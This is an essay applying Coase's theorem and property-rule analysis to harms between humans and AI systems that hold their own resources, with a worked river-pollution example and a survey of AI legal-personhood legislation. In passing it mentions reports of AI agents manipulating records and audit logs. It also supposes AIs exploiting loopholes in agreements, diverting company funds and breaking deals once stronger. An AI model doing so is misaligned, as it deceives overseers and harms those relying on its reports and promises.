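# Property Rights and Coasean Bargaining as a Remedy for Harms Between Human and AI Actors

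## The problem and Coase's answer to it

Coasean bargaining is a way of dealing with the harm that one party's activity does to another. A rule first settles who has the right to do what, and the parties then trade those rights until no further trade would leave both better off. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), and economists and lawyers have since applied it to problems such as pollution, accidents and divorce. It also bears on whether humans who control 99% of the world's resources would be safe in their share if a powerful AI with its own goals controlled the other 1%.

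Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), has given one reason to think so. His argument rests on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with about the same resources could also do, and gain about as much influence. If humans had 99% of the resources and the AI had 1%, they could split into 99 coalitions of 1% each, have every coalition copy the AI, and expect to keep 99% of the influence. The influence has to be useful for many different goals, because people do not yet know everything they will want. Copying also only works if humans have aligned AI systems that think as well as the unaligned one. Otherwise the unaligned AI would find strategies that no human could follow.

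That argument is about the size of shares. But a side can keep its whole share and still find it worth less because of what the other side does nearby, as when a factory on one acre of a valley pollutes the water for the rest. Christiano himself lists threats among the cases where the assumption breaks down, and he thinks that actors will probably not each decide alone about their own slice of the universe. If what happens on one slice affects the others, trading rights is one way for the owners to settle the matter.

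### Pigou's tax and Coase's objection

Economists call such a leak an externality: a cost or benefit that one party's activity creates for another, who has not agreed to it and neither pays nor is paid for it. The idea is older than the word. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), the word entered the literature only in the late 1950s, and Coase never used it, because he thought it implied that the state had to step in.

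Arthur Pigou had described the same problem in *The Economics of Welfare* using two "net products". The private net product of an investment is what it yields to the investor, and the social net product is what it yields to everybody. Investors consider only the private net product. If A, while serving B for pay, incidentally harms C, and C cannot enforce compensation, the two products diverge and A carries the activity further than is good for the community. Pigou concluded that some specific interferences with the market would raise the national dividend (roughly, national income).

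The intervention that later economists named after Pigou is a tax. A factory owner would pay an amount that rises with the smoke and equals the monetary value of the damage it does. Coase mentions two other remedies that economists drew from the same analysis, making the owner liable to the neighbours for the damage or keeping factories out of residential districts. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) adds a subsidy for activities that benefit others without compensation.

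Coase thought all of these remedies answer the wrong question, which is how to restrain A from harming B. Restraining A also harms A. He took the case of a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor at work next door. Silencing the machines would have meant more doctoring but fewer sweets. For a polluted stream, he similarly asked whether the fish that die are worth more or less than the product that the pollution makes possible. In his words, "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm", and nobody can tell which harm is more serious without putting a value on both.

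Many readers found this outrageous. Medema collects some of the reactions, including William Baumol's remark that on this reasoning a murder victim is always an accessory to the crime, and the complaint that small children on a pedestrian crossing would count as "hitting" the cars. Medema replies that Coase made no claim about who ought to pay. Reciprocity is a point about costs and doesn't change who is to blame, so a person can accept it and still hold that polluters should pay the full cost.

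Some people will deny that a loss to an AI matters morally. They may be right, in which case the total that Coase wanted to maximise includes only human gains and losses. Bargaining still applies, because an AI that gives something up will require payment whether or not its loss matters morally, and the people bargaining with it have to deal with the price it asks.

### The farmer and the cattle-raiser

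Coase illustrated his argument with a farmer and a cattle-raiser on adjoining land with no fence between them. A herd of one, two, three or four steers destroys 1, 3, 6 or 10 tons of crops a year, respectively, and the crops are worth $1 a ton. Adding a third steer therefore destroys another $3 of crops a year.

If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he pays $3 a year for what the third steer destroys, and he keeps it only if the extra meat covers this and his other costs. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to keep two steers instead of three, and he gives up that payment by keeping the third. The third steer costs him $3 under either rule, so he keeps the same number of steers.

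A variation shows why it can be a mistake to look only at the party who does the damage. Let the farmer's crop sell for $12 and cost $10 to grow, a net gain of $2, and let the cattle do $3 of damage to it, for which the cattle-raiser is liable. The cattle-raiser would be glad to pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the field bare, and the farmer would take anything over $2. They strike a deal and the *victim* stops. Compensation without the chance to bargain would miss this, and Coase pointed out that it would leave too much land under crops and too few cattle on the hills. (A fence, at $9 a year, is another way out, and it pays for itself once the herd reaches four.)

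The argument grew out of Coase's work on radio. In 1959 he proposed that broadcasters should own their frequencies and trade them, and argued that this would resolve interference. Aaron Director, who edited the University of Chicago journal to which Coase sent the paper, thought this section was wrong and asked him to cut it. Coase refused, and went to Director's house to defend it before some of the best economists in the country. George Stigler later recalled a vote of twenty to one against Coase at the start of the evening and twenty-one to none for him at the end. Medema notes that nobody actually took a vote, but Coase agreed that the story gave the right impression of the evening. Director urged Coase to write a more general version of the argument, which became the 1960 article. Stigler named the result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook.

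### What the theorem claims

Coase never set out to state a theorem, and the literature contains dozens of conflicting versions of it. Medema's careful version has two parts that require different assumptions.

The first, the efficiency claim, is that if the parties are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will put resources to an efficient use whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase used "efficient" to mean that the total value of production is as high as possible. Many later writers use the weaker Pareto standard, under which an outcome is efficient when no change would help one party without hurting another.

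The second claim, invariance, is that the parties will arrive at the *same* efficient use whoever holds the rights at the start. This requires two further assumptions, that wealth does not limit people's ability to pay what something is worth to them and that their utility functions are "uniformly affine" in private goods. The simplest case is quasi-linear utility, in which a person's utility is the value they place on the thing at issue plus the amount of money they hold, so an extra dollar adds the same utility whether they are rich or poor.

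With quasi-linear utility the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let q be the amount of pollution, g(q) the polluter's gain from it and d(q) the victim's loss. If the polluter holds money m₁ and the victim holds money m₂, then

- the polluter's utility is g(q) + m₁,
- the victim's utility is −d(q) + m₂,
- and the sum of the two is g(q) − d(q) + (m₁ + m₂).

A payment from one to the other lowers one m and raises the other by the same amount, so it drops out of the sum. If q does not maximize g(q) − d(q), moving to the q that does would increase the sum, and some payment would split the increase so that both gain. Rational parties who can bargain for free will therefore agree on the best q, which is the efficiency claim. Since neither g nor d depends on how much money anybody has, the best q is the same whoever began with the valuable right, which is the invariance claim. If people cared more about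 clean water as they got richer, d would change with their wealth, and the two initial assignments of the right could lead to different amounts of pollution, both efficient.

Lü has recently tried to prove the theorem from the ground up, in a model with n agents and m indivisible items, both finite, so there are n^m ways to share the items out. Agents trade only when both prefer the result, so no chain of trades can lead back to where it began, and trading must eventually stop. But it can stop while a better allocation is still available. If three owners each want what the next one holds, no two of them have a trade to make, even though a three-way swap would please them all. Lü finds that some readings of the theorem are false and that one is true for what the paper calls ideal exchanges. So even without friction, the outcome depends on what kinds of deals people can make.

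### A plant, a river and a town

An AI can take the cattle-raiser's place. Suppose an AI principal, meaning an AI system that controls resources and uses them to pursue its own goals, runs a plant on a river, upstream of a human town. (The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) has a similar example with a town and a paper mill, where the river also serves kayakers, anglers and a water treatment works.) The plant can discharge nothing, some or a lot. The AI and the town measure their gains and losses in a currency they both accept.

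| Discharge level | AI principal's gain | Town's loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Level 1 is best because the first step up brings the AI 70 and costs the town 20, while the second brings only another 30 and costs another 60. The numbers also illustrate what Coase meant by reciprocal harm, because a complete ban gives a total of 0, which is lower than the total when the plant can discharge without limit.

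Pigou's tax would work here. If the AI had to pay a tax equal to the town's loss, it would keep 50 at level 1 and 20 at level 2, so it would choose level 1. But somebody would have to know the town's loss at each level and have enough power over the AI to collect the tax. It is not obvious who that would be in a world where AI principals hold their own resources.

Bargaining can reach level 1 without a tax. Suppose first that the AI has the right to discharge. Without a deal, it goes to level 2, gaining 100 while the town loses 80. These payoffs are called the disagreement point. Dropping to level 1 would reduce the AI's gain by 30 and the town's loss by 60, so any payment from the town between 30 and 60 would leave both better off. If they split the gain evenly, the town pays 45. The AI then ends with 70 + 45 = 115, and the town with −20 − 45 = −65. They stop at level 1 because moving to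 level 0 would lose the AI another 70 and save the town only 20.

Suppose instead that the town has a right to clean water. The disagreement point is now level 0, where neither side gains or loses anything. Going up to level 1 is worth 70 to the AI and costs the town 20, so the AI can offer any price between 20 and 70. Splitting the surplus evenly again gives a price of 45, though the match with the earlier price is a coincidence of the numbers. The AI ends with 70 − 45 = 25, and the town with −20 + 45 = 25.

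| Who holds the right | Payoffs with no deal (AI, town) | Who pays, and the range | Payoffs at a price of 45 (AI, town) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI may discharge | 100, −80 | Town pays 30 to 60 | 115, −65 |
| Town may have clean water | 0, 0 | AI pays 20 to 70 | 25, 25 |

The river ends up in the same condition in both rows, and both totals are 50, as the theorem implies. But the people in the town are 90 better off in one row than in the other, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

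This partly answers the question about the 99%. A party that bargains freely does at least as well as it would with no deal, and usually better. But a party with a poor disagreement point can still end up badly off. The town that pays 45 gains from the bargain, since it would have lost 80 without one, but it is still 65 worse off than if the plant had never discharged anything.

The parties' ability to bargain over each step also matters. If the only choices were level 0 and level 2, a town with the right to clean water would accept level 2 for a payment of between 80 and 100, and the total would be 20 instead of 50. This is why Coase insisted on looking at such problems both in total and at the margin.

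### What happens when the assumptions slip

Small changes to the river case show what the assumptions are doing.

The town's wealth can affect the outcome. If the AI has the right to discharge and would accept no less than 30 to cut back, a town that can raise only 25 cannot make the deal, and the discharge stays at level 2. If the town holds the right, the AI pays instead, and the discharge is at level 1. The town may be able to borrow what it lacks, depending on what it is losing. If the loss is income, say from fishing, it could borrow against the 60 it would save, but the pleasure of a clean river produces no money to repay a lender. Medema makes the same distinction between bargains over wealth, where borrowing solves the problem when transactions are costless, and bargains over subjective values, where it may not.

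The argument also assumes that the parties are rational. People often ask more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it, and when owning the thing raises its value to them, economists call this the endowment effect. If the townspeople came to see clean water as theirs and wanted 75 to accept level 1, the AI would not buy, because level 1 is worth only 70 to it, and the discharge would stay at level 0.

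Making a deal also costs money. Suppose the lawyers, meetings and water testing cost 40 in all. If the AI has the right, a deal would create a gain of only 30, so the two sides don't make one, and the discharge stays at level 2 with a total of 20. If the town has the right, a deal would create a gain of 50, so they make one and reach level 1, with a total of 10 after costs. In all three cases, the first assignment of the right determines what happens to the river, contrary to the invariance claim.

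### Transaction costs and the benchmark

Economists have argued most about that third change, partly because they disagree on what a transaction cost is. Coase's own list covers finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Under this narrow definition, each side can still have private information even when there are no transaction costs. The AI might know what the discharge is worth to it while the town can only guess, and bargaining could then fail because both sides bluff. Other writers use a broader definition that includes the cost of information, so without transaction costs everybody would know everything about everybody else and bluffing would be impossible.

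Medema concludes that the theorem is false in the narrow sense, because bluffing and other strategic behaviour can prevent a good deal even when meetings and contracts are free. In the wide sense it is true, but critics call it a tautology, since anything that stops an efficient bargain then seems to count as a transaction cost. Medema chooses the wide sense and answers that every provable theorem is a tautology. That is logically fair, but the wide sense requires a lot, including fully specified rights, transferable utility, and free information for everyone the deal affects. Stigler compared such a world to a physical world without friction. Ralph d'Arge pointed out that it would have no externalities left to bargain over, since the parties would have dealt with each one before it arose.

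None of this would have troubled Coase, who meant the costless case as a benchmark. The economists he was arguing with already assumed a world without friction, and he wanted to show that Pigou's remedies are unnecessary in such a world. By Medema's count, the negotiation argument fills 14 of the article's 44 pages. Most of the rest is about the real world, where markets, firms and governments are all costly to run and work imperfectly, so the sensible course is to compare them case by case, along with the option of doing nothing. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, a commentary on the article, connects the two parts by showing that the court decisions Coase discusses look arbitrary in a costless world but much more reasonable in one full of transaction costs.

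Read this way, the theorem is useful for diagnosing why bargaining fails. If the plant and the town end up at level 2, at least one assumption has failed, and we can look for it. The theorem is not a policy or a prediction that people will strike good bargains. Medema points out that no real policy problem meets its assumptions, and that relaxing any of them removes the guarantee. Anyone who hopes that property rights will prevent conflict between humans and AI systems therefore has to show that the assumptions come close enough to holding, or that something else can make up for the ones that fail.

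### AI principals and AI delegates

AI systems can enter such a bargain in two roles. An AI principal keeps the gains for itself, as the plant's operator in the river case does when the town pays it 45. An AI delegate negotiates or acts for a human or an organisation. If a company owned the plant and used an AI to negotiate with the town, the dispute would be an ordinary one between two groups of people, and the AI's role would be like a lawyer's.

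With an AI delegate, the concern is whether it gets its client a good deal and reports honestly. If it does not, a human or a company on each side can still own property, sign a contract and answer for a breach. With an AI principal, none of this can be assumed. There may be no law under which the AI can own the right to discharge, or under which the town can sue it. The river example also assumes a currency that both sides value, but an AI principal might care about energy or computing time instead of money, and the town would then have to offer those.

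The two roles are easy to confuse. Séb Krier's proposal to have AI agents bargain on people's behalf, for example, is about delegates, and so are experiments in which a language model buys or sells for a client. They bear on whether AI can lower transaction costs, but are much weaker evidence on whether an AI principal would keep a deal it had come to regret. Both roles can also occur in one negotiation, as when the town sends a delegate to talk to the principal upstream.

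For the bargain over the river to come off outside the benchmark, and to last, seven things have to go right:

1. Someone has defined the right to use the river clearly enough to trade it, and has settled whether the plant or the town starts with it.
2. The right has a suitable form of protection, which might be a need for the holder's consent, compensation for damage, or a ban on giving the right up at all.
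3. The AI and the town find a price, although each can gain by hiding what the deal is worth to it.
4. Everybody whom the discharge affects has a part in the deal, including people further downstream.
5. Neither side can make money by threatening a harm that it would otherwise have no reason to do.
6. Each side can rely on the other's promise after the money has changed hands.
7. The deal still holds when one side has become far stronger than it was on the day of signing.

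## Defining the right and deciding who starts with it

Before the AI and the town can trade the right to use the river, they have to agree on what the right covers. This was easy in the river example because the discharge had three levels that both sides could see. Defining a real entitlement (the legal term for the right at issue) requires settling at least five things.

| What the right must specify | For the river | What can happen otherwise |
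| --- | --- | --- |
| The resource | The stretch from the plant's outflow to the town's water intake | The AI moves its pipe to a tributary |
| The permitted effect | Level 1, as a limit for each day | The AI saves up a year's discharge and releases it in a week |
| The measurement | An independent laboratory samples the water at the intake every hour | The two sides disagree about whether there has been a breach |
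| Who may hold and sell it | The town as a whole, by a vote of its council | The AI pays a mayor, and the next mayor denies that the town sold anything |
| Who answers for a breach | A named owner with enough money to pay | The town wins in court against a company with nothing in it |

Measurement needs particular care when one party is an AI. The town would do better to test the water than to rely on the plant's own records, even though reading those records would be the cheapest check. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of a plan for AI-run companies, mentions recent reports of AI agents that manipulated records and audit logs, and raises the question of how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence.

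### Resources without fences

Rights over land and chattels (movable goods, such as a truck or a cow) are easy to define. A surveyor can mark out a field, a cow is in one place at a time, and the owner can usually find out who has trespassed. Rights over air are harder to define because the smoke from a hundred chimneys mixes, and a resident who measures dirty air doesn't know whose smoke it is. In orbit, a collision between two satellites leaves debris that can endanger other operators for years, so a right to a place in orbit would have to limit the risk its holder may create for everyone else. On a shared computer network, the delay one user causes depends on how much traffic everyone else is sending at that moment.

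People can sometimes draw a boundary where nature has none, as with radio. Leo Herzel suggested a market in broadcast frequencies in 1951. Medema explains that Herzel did not deal with interference between stations, but Coase's 1959 paper did. Coase also accepted that bargaining might cost too much where there were many parties or poor information. That would strengthen the case for regulation, and he thought the regulator should then aim for the result a working market would have reached.

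Radio suits this treatment because a receiver can detect who is transmitting, on what frequency and how strongly. Where a harm is hard to trace, the parties can trade something countable that goes along with it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a parent whose child has asthma and whose AI agent charges diesel trucks for entering the street. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Counting the trucks is enough, so nobody has to trace the fumes. But the count may not match the harm, for example if a driver parks round the corner with the engine running. An AI that is good at finding easy ways to keep to the letter of an agreement would probably find many gaps like this.

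### Whether an AI system can own the right

An AI principal can trade the right only if it can hold it, and in late 2026 no AI system in the United States can. US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, so they have no rights or duties of their own (Alexander and Caviola, 2026, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*). The AI at the plant therefore cannot own the plant, the right to discharge or the 45 that the town pays, and the town cannot sue it.

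A legal person does not have to be human or conscious. Companies, for example, own land and go to court. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) mentions the traditional view that traces this idea to a 1250 commentary in which Pope Innocent IV described monasteries as having certain rights. American judges could arguably treat an AI system as a legal person too, and several states have passed laws to prevent this.

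Idaho was the first state to exclude AI from legal personhood, in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Tennessee's code excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs and any type of machine from its definition of a "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Alexander and Caviola count 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. They expect little immediate effect because AI systems already had no rights.

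AI was almost an afterthought in the early bills, whose sponsors were mainly worried about rights for animals and the environment. As The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) recounts, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River in November 2024. Three months later a state legislator introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities, and it covered AI along with atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. (Everett's vote adds a possible holder that the river example left out, namely the river.)

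Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin deal specifically with AI and would prevent an AI system from owning property, holding corporate office, marrying or bearing responsibility for a harm. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* was still in committee in April 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March, but the last step listed in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) is that the bill joined the Senate's list of bills awaiting a vote on 21 April. It probably did not become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools that June as one of the only exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. In Utah, the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the existing law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending in June.

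Delaware is considering a move in the other direction. In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and Norm Ai's head, John Nay, proposed a new type of company with an AI agent in charge. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes this as something no one has offered AI agents before. The artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. At the end of November 2026 it was still a proposal, and according to Fasken the bill awaits the state legislature's return in January 2027.

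An AIC could hold the right to discharge, but the AI would still be a delegate with an unusual amount of freedom, not a principal. Under the June 2026 draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), each AIC has exactly one "member", who is either a human or an ordinary Delaware entity such as a corporation, and never another AIC. The member owns the profits and the right to receive payments out of the company's assets. If the town paid the AIC 45 to cut back, the member could end up with the money.

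Hoel and Aguirre are more worried, because they think such a company would in practice give the AI agent a corporation's rights. They want the law to require that humans control AI systems, register them, and can read their decisions in court. Their concern is reasonable, because an AI that runs a company decides what it buys and whom it pays, and could use the money for its own ends as long as the member doesn't notice or doesn't mind. But such an AI has no secure property, so it has little reason to stop discharging in return for a payment that somebody else can take away. The AIC would therefore do little to support a bargain with a real AI principal.

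### Who answers for the harm

Nobody can sue an AI today, so a victim has to find a responsible person or company, such as the developer or the user. Alexander and Caviola think existing law can deal with the harms today's language models cause, possibly through strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. They are more worried about advanced agents that act on their own, because a court might find no person or company whose negligence led to the harm. Some scholars, including Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, would let advanced AI systems own property, in part so that the law could hold them to account.

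Opponents of AI personhood worry about the same gap. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said it would stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 with a similar purpose in criminal cases. The two camps disagree about whether the AI itself should pay or only the people behind it.

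Under Delaware's draft, the company pays for harm. Courts often need to know what a defendant knew and intended, which is hard to establish when a machine makes the decisions. The draft therefore presumes that the AI knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intended any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The company must also hold enough capital for its business, including a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The member is not liable for the company's debts except in a few cases, such as fraud or failing to keep the company adequately capitalised.

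James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, objects that this could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that this is the aim and says in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state is trying to define exactly where liability falls.

The river example shows why the amount of capital matters. Suppose the town holds the right and has sold the plant permission for level 1, but the plant goes to level 2 anyway. It gains another 30 and costs the town another 60. An owner who expects to pay the 60 will not do this. But if the owner has already taken money out of the company that runs the plant, leaving only 10 when the town sues, the breach costs the owner 10 and yields a profit of 20.

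Requiring the company to keep 60 in the bank would fix this for a single plant run by a single company. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that such requirements lose their effect with AI entities, because an owner can create them at almost no cost and split an activity among many (abstract posted in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). The plant's owner could set up six companies, each holding 10 and running one pipe. The total is still 60, but if one pipe does all the damage, the town can recover only 10.

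Zucca proposes adding up the liability of all entities under common control. He would also make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it, because many entities run on the same model and one defect can cause harm across all of them at once. He finds that a developer bears only a small fraction of that harm under current rules. "Common control" would be hard to define for AI principals, because two copies of one AI might have no owner in common and still make the same decision on the same day.

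### Wealth changes what people will pay

Even when the right is fully defined and bargaining is free, it matters who starts with the right. In the river example, the plant ended up at level 1 under either assignment because the example assumed the town's loss didn't depend on its wealth. Krier doubts this holds in practice. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now, but who would have asked for more if he had been better off.

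Suppose the people of the town would give up a fifth of their money to go from level 1 to level 0. If they have 100, they will pay up to 20, as in the original example, and the AI won't stop because stopping would lose it 70. If they have 400, they will pay up to 80, so the two sides can agree on any price between 70 and 80. A town with 400 that already held the right would turn down any offer the AI could afford. So the town gets a clean river only if it is rich enough.

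The right to one river would not raise a town's wealth from 100 to 400, but a settlement between humans and AI systems would have to assign rights over air, water, land, orbits and networks, and the side that received most of them would be richer in every later negotiation. The efficient level is 1 when the town is poor and 0 when it is rich, so efficiency can't determine which assignment to choose.

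Wealth may affect only the human side of the bargain. People generally spend more on clean water, quiet and health as they get richer, but an AI that turns resources into progress on its goal at a constant rate would value the first level of discharge at 70 however much it owned. The endowment effect is another reason the first assignment may persist.

### Who chooses the baseline

Krier calls deciding who starts with which right "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", because it determines who ends up richer. He would begin with the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced and leave changes to democratic politics. He considers democratic institutions slow and often captured by special interests, but thinks AI agents could improve them by learning what citizens want and deliberating on their behalf. He admits that this might also give local objectors more power to block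 things than they have ever had. He wants basic property rights to stay fairly stable, because people won't invest much in something if the right to it can always be renegotiated.

This answer is sensible when the AI systems are delegates, because the people they represent already have votes and existing law already defines what those people own. AI principals have no votes, and existing law gives them nothing. If the parties started from existing law, the right would go to the town or to whichever human or company legally owned the plant. Before a democratic vote could change that, someone would have to decide who can vote. Alexander and Caviola warn that if AI systems could vote, one company could create very large numbers of digital voters by copying them.

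If only humans vote, AI principals will face a baseline they had no part in choosing, and they may respect it only as long as they have to. That risk would give human voters a reason to leave AI principals with something worth keeping. A human-only vote is still more workable than one that includes AIs, because if AIs could vote, anyone could win by making copies of them.

### When payments attract more plants

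The example so far assumes one plant that was already on the river. But who starts with the right also affects how many plants there will be, and when that number can change, a successful bargain can make matters worse.

The river example left out the fixed cost of running a plant, c. At level 1 the plant brings in 70 and does 20 of harm, so it adds 70 − 20 − c = 50 − c to the total and is worth having only if c is less than 50.

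Suppose AI principals hold the right to discharge, and the town pays each plant 45 to cut back from level 2 to level 1. A plant then earns 70 + 45 = 115. If it costs 110 to run, an AI will build it and make a profit of 5. Without bargaining there would be no payment, and no AI would build the plant, because it would earn only 100 by discharging at level 2. The town pays 45 and suffers 20 of harm, so it is 65 worse off. Together, the AI and the town are 60 worse off than if the plant had not been built (5 − 65 = −60).

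If the town holds the right, the AI has to buy permission before it builds. It will pay at most 70 − c, and the town will accept no less than 20, so they can agree only if c is below 50.

| Cost of running the plant | Effect on the total at level 1 | Does an AI build it if AIs hold the right? | Does an AI build it if the town holds the right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | +20 | Yes | Yes, at a price between 20 and 40 |
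| 80 | −30 | Yes, even without the payment | No |
| 110 | −60 | Yes, but only for the payment | No |

In a world without transaction costs, the town could avoid the bad plants by paying AIs not to build them. An AI that expects to make 5 would accept anything more than that, and the town would pay up to 65. But then another AI could arrive with the same plan, or claim to have one, and the town would have to pay it too. The town would need a deal with everybody who might ever build on the river. The Coase theorem assumes that everyone affected can take part in the bargain, which is least realistic for parties who don't exist yet.

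Cheap copying makes this worse. Suppose a human company would spend 110 on machinery and materials and 20 on managers. At a total cost of 130, a payment of 45 would not make building worthwhile. An AI that can run the next plant with a copy of itself avoids most of the 20, so it builds. If it builds ten such plants and the harms add up, the town is 650 worse off and the AI gains a little under 50.

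Steel and suitable sites would limit the number of plants, but there may be hardly any limit on the number of AI agents on a shared network. If each agent had the right to send a set amount of traffic, and other users paid it to send less, it would be worth making another copy whenever the payment exceeded the small cost of running one. A limit on each agent fails for much the same reason that Zucca's capital requirements fail when applied to each company separately.

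The number of victims can also grow. If every settlement on the river had its own right to clean water and received 45 for putting up with 20 of harm, some people would found settlements just to collect the money. AI systems could do the same if they were able to hold such rights.

A cap on the number of rights deals with most of this. Suppose there are ten rights to discharge, each good for one plant, and no more will be issued. Anyone who wants to build another plant has to buy a right from a holder. The town can also buy a right and retire it, which would be pointless without a cap because a new plant would come with a new right.

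An AI holds one of the ten rights and could run a plant at cost c, which would earn it 115 − c. The plant would leave the town 65 worse off, so the town will pay up to 65 for the right. They can make a deal whenever 65 is more than 115 − c, that is, whenever c is more than 50, which is exactly when the plant would reduce the total. If c is 110, the town can buy the right for any price between 5 and 65, and the AI doesn't build the plant.

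The cap works only if it limits total discharge. If every new company or AI system received a right when it was created, the number of rights would grow with the number of copies. The town also needs enough money to buy the rights, and all ten could cost as much as 650. Whoever receives the rights at the start gets something valuable for free.

How the authorities hand out the rights can also bring back the problem. If they announce that every plant operating next January will receive a right, AIs have a reason to build as many plants as possible before then. The authorities can remove that reason by giving rights only to plants that were running on a set date before the announcement.

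## Choosing between consent, compensation and prohibition

Suppose the authorities have defined the right to clean water and given it to the town. They still have to decide what the town can do when the AI wants to discharge into the water. The law might let the town refuse, or only let it collect compensation afterwards. It might also forbid the town to agree, however much the AI offers.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers the usual names for these options. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to pay a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may infringe it if they pay damages set by a court or other third party. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not give it up even by consent. All three rules can apply to the same house. A neighbour who wants it needs the owner's consent,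 the government can take it for a public project at an assessed value, and a sale the owner agreed to while drunk may have no effect.

### When each kind of protection makes sense

A property rule works well when the parties are few and know each other. The state must decide who starts with the right, but it doesn't have to work out what the right is worth. If it gives the right to the party who values it less, the other party can easily buy it.

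Getting everyone's consent can be too difficult or expensive, though. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there, so the park is worth $10 million and would cost $8 million. But each owner has a reason to ask for more than $8,000 to get a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough owners ask for more than $10,000, there will be no park. The townspeople can also prevent the purchase by pretending not to care about parks and leaving others to pay. A liability rule avoids the first problem because an official sets the price of each parcel, and a tax on those who benefit avoids the second. Accidents are a more extreme case, since a driver can't find everyone he might hit and buy their permission in advance.

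The official price may be wrong. If an owner asks $12,000 when his neighbours sold for $10,000, a court can't easily tell whether he is bluffing or is attached to the place.

For this reason Calabresi and Melamed would not use liability rules for everything. They argue that a thief shouldn't be able to simply pay an assessed price for what he took, because his willingness to pay it doesn't prove that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner. Unlike the driver, he also knew in advance whom he would take it from and could have made an offer. The law therefore adds a penalty on top of the value, to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them.

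The choice between requiring consent and requiring only compensation matters a great deal if some AI principals are rich. If damages were the only protection for humans' property rights, an AI could take a town's houses one at a time, paying the assessed price for each without the owner's consent. The owners would keep the value of their property as a court measured it, but they would have no say over what they owned.

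Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a sale. The sale may hurt many outsiders who can't organise to stop it, as when a landowner sells to a polluter. Some harms to outsiders can't acceptably be measured in money, such as the distress people feel at seeing someone sell himself into slavery. People may also want to stop themselves from giving in to a temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. And a generation that can tolerate pollution may leave later generations with damage they can't reverse.

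They also warn that a ban can be a hidden way of favouring one group. A law that stops a town from selling its right to clean water might protect the townspeople's long-run interests, or it might keep the beaches beautiful for a rich resort while the townspeople lose their factory jobs.

### Damages on the river

A liability rule would let the AI discharge as much as it liked and pay the town for the harm. If the court measures the harm accurately, this works just like Pigou's tax. The AI chooses level 1 without any negotiation, because it keeps 50 after paying the town, compared with only 20 at level 2.

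The AI could also start with the right, under the same weak protection. The town could then order the AI to cut back, but would have to compensate it for its loss. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that legal writers had missed this option. If the compensation were accurate, the town would pay 30 to bring the plant down to level 1 and stop there.

| Rule | Discharge if the parties make no deal | AI | Town | Total |
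| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The town may refuse | Level 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI may discharge if it pays damages | Level 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The AI may discharge freely | Level 2 | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| The town may order a cut if it compensates the AI | Level 1 | 100 | −50 | 50 |

Both compensation rules reach level 1 without a deal, so the choice between them can depend on who ought to be richer. Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal, pollutes a wealthy district and employs poor workers. Making the wealthy residents pay for better coal would clean the air and let the workers keep their jobs.

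Both rules depend on a court's estimate of the harm. Suppose the court counts only 40% of it, perhaps because some illnesses take decades to appear or some victims never sue. The AI then pays 8 at level 1 and 32 at level 2, leaving it 62 or 68, so it chooses level 2. More generally, if the court counts a fraction f of the harm, the AI keeps 70 − 20f at level 1 and 100 − 80f at level 2, so it prefers level 1 only if f is more than one half.

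Overestimating the harm is the less serious error in this example. The AI would give up level 1 only if damages there exceeded 70, which is 3.5 times the true harm. With these numbers, a court that is unsure how much harm it has missed would therefore do better to err on the high side.

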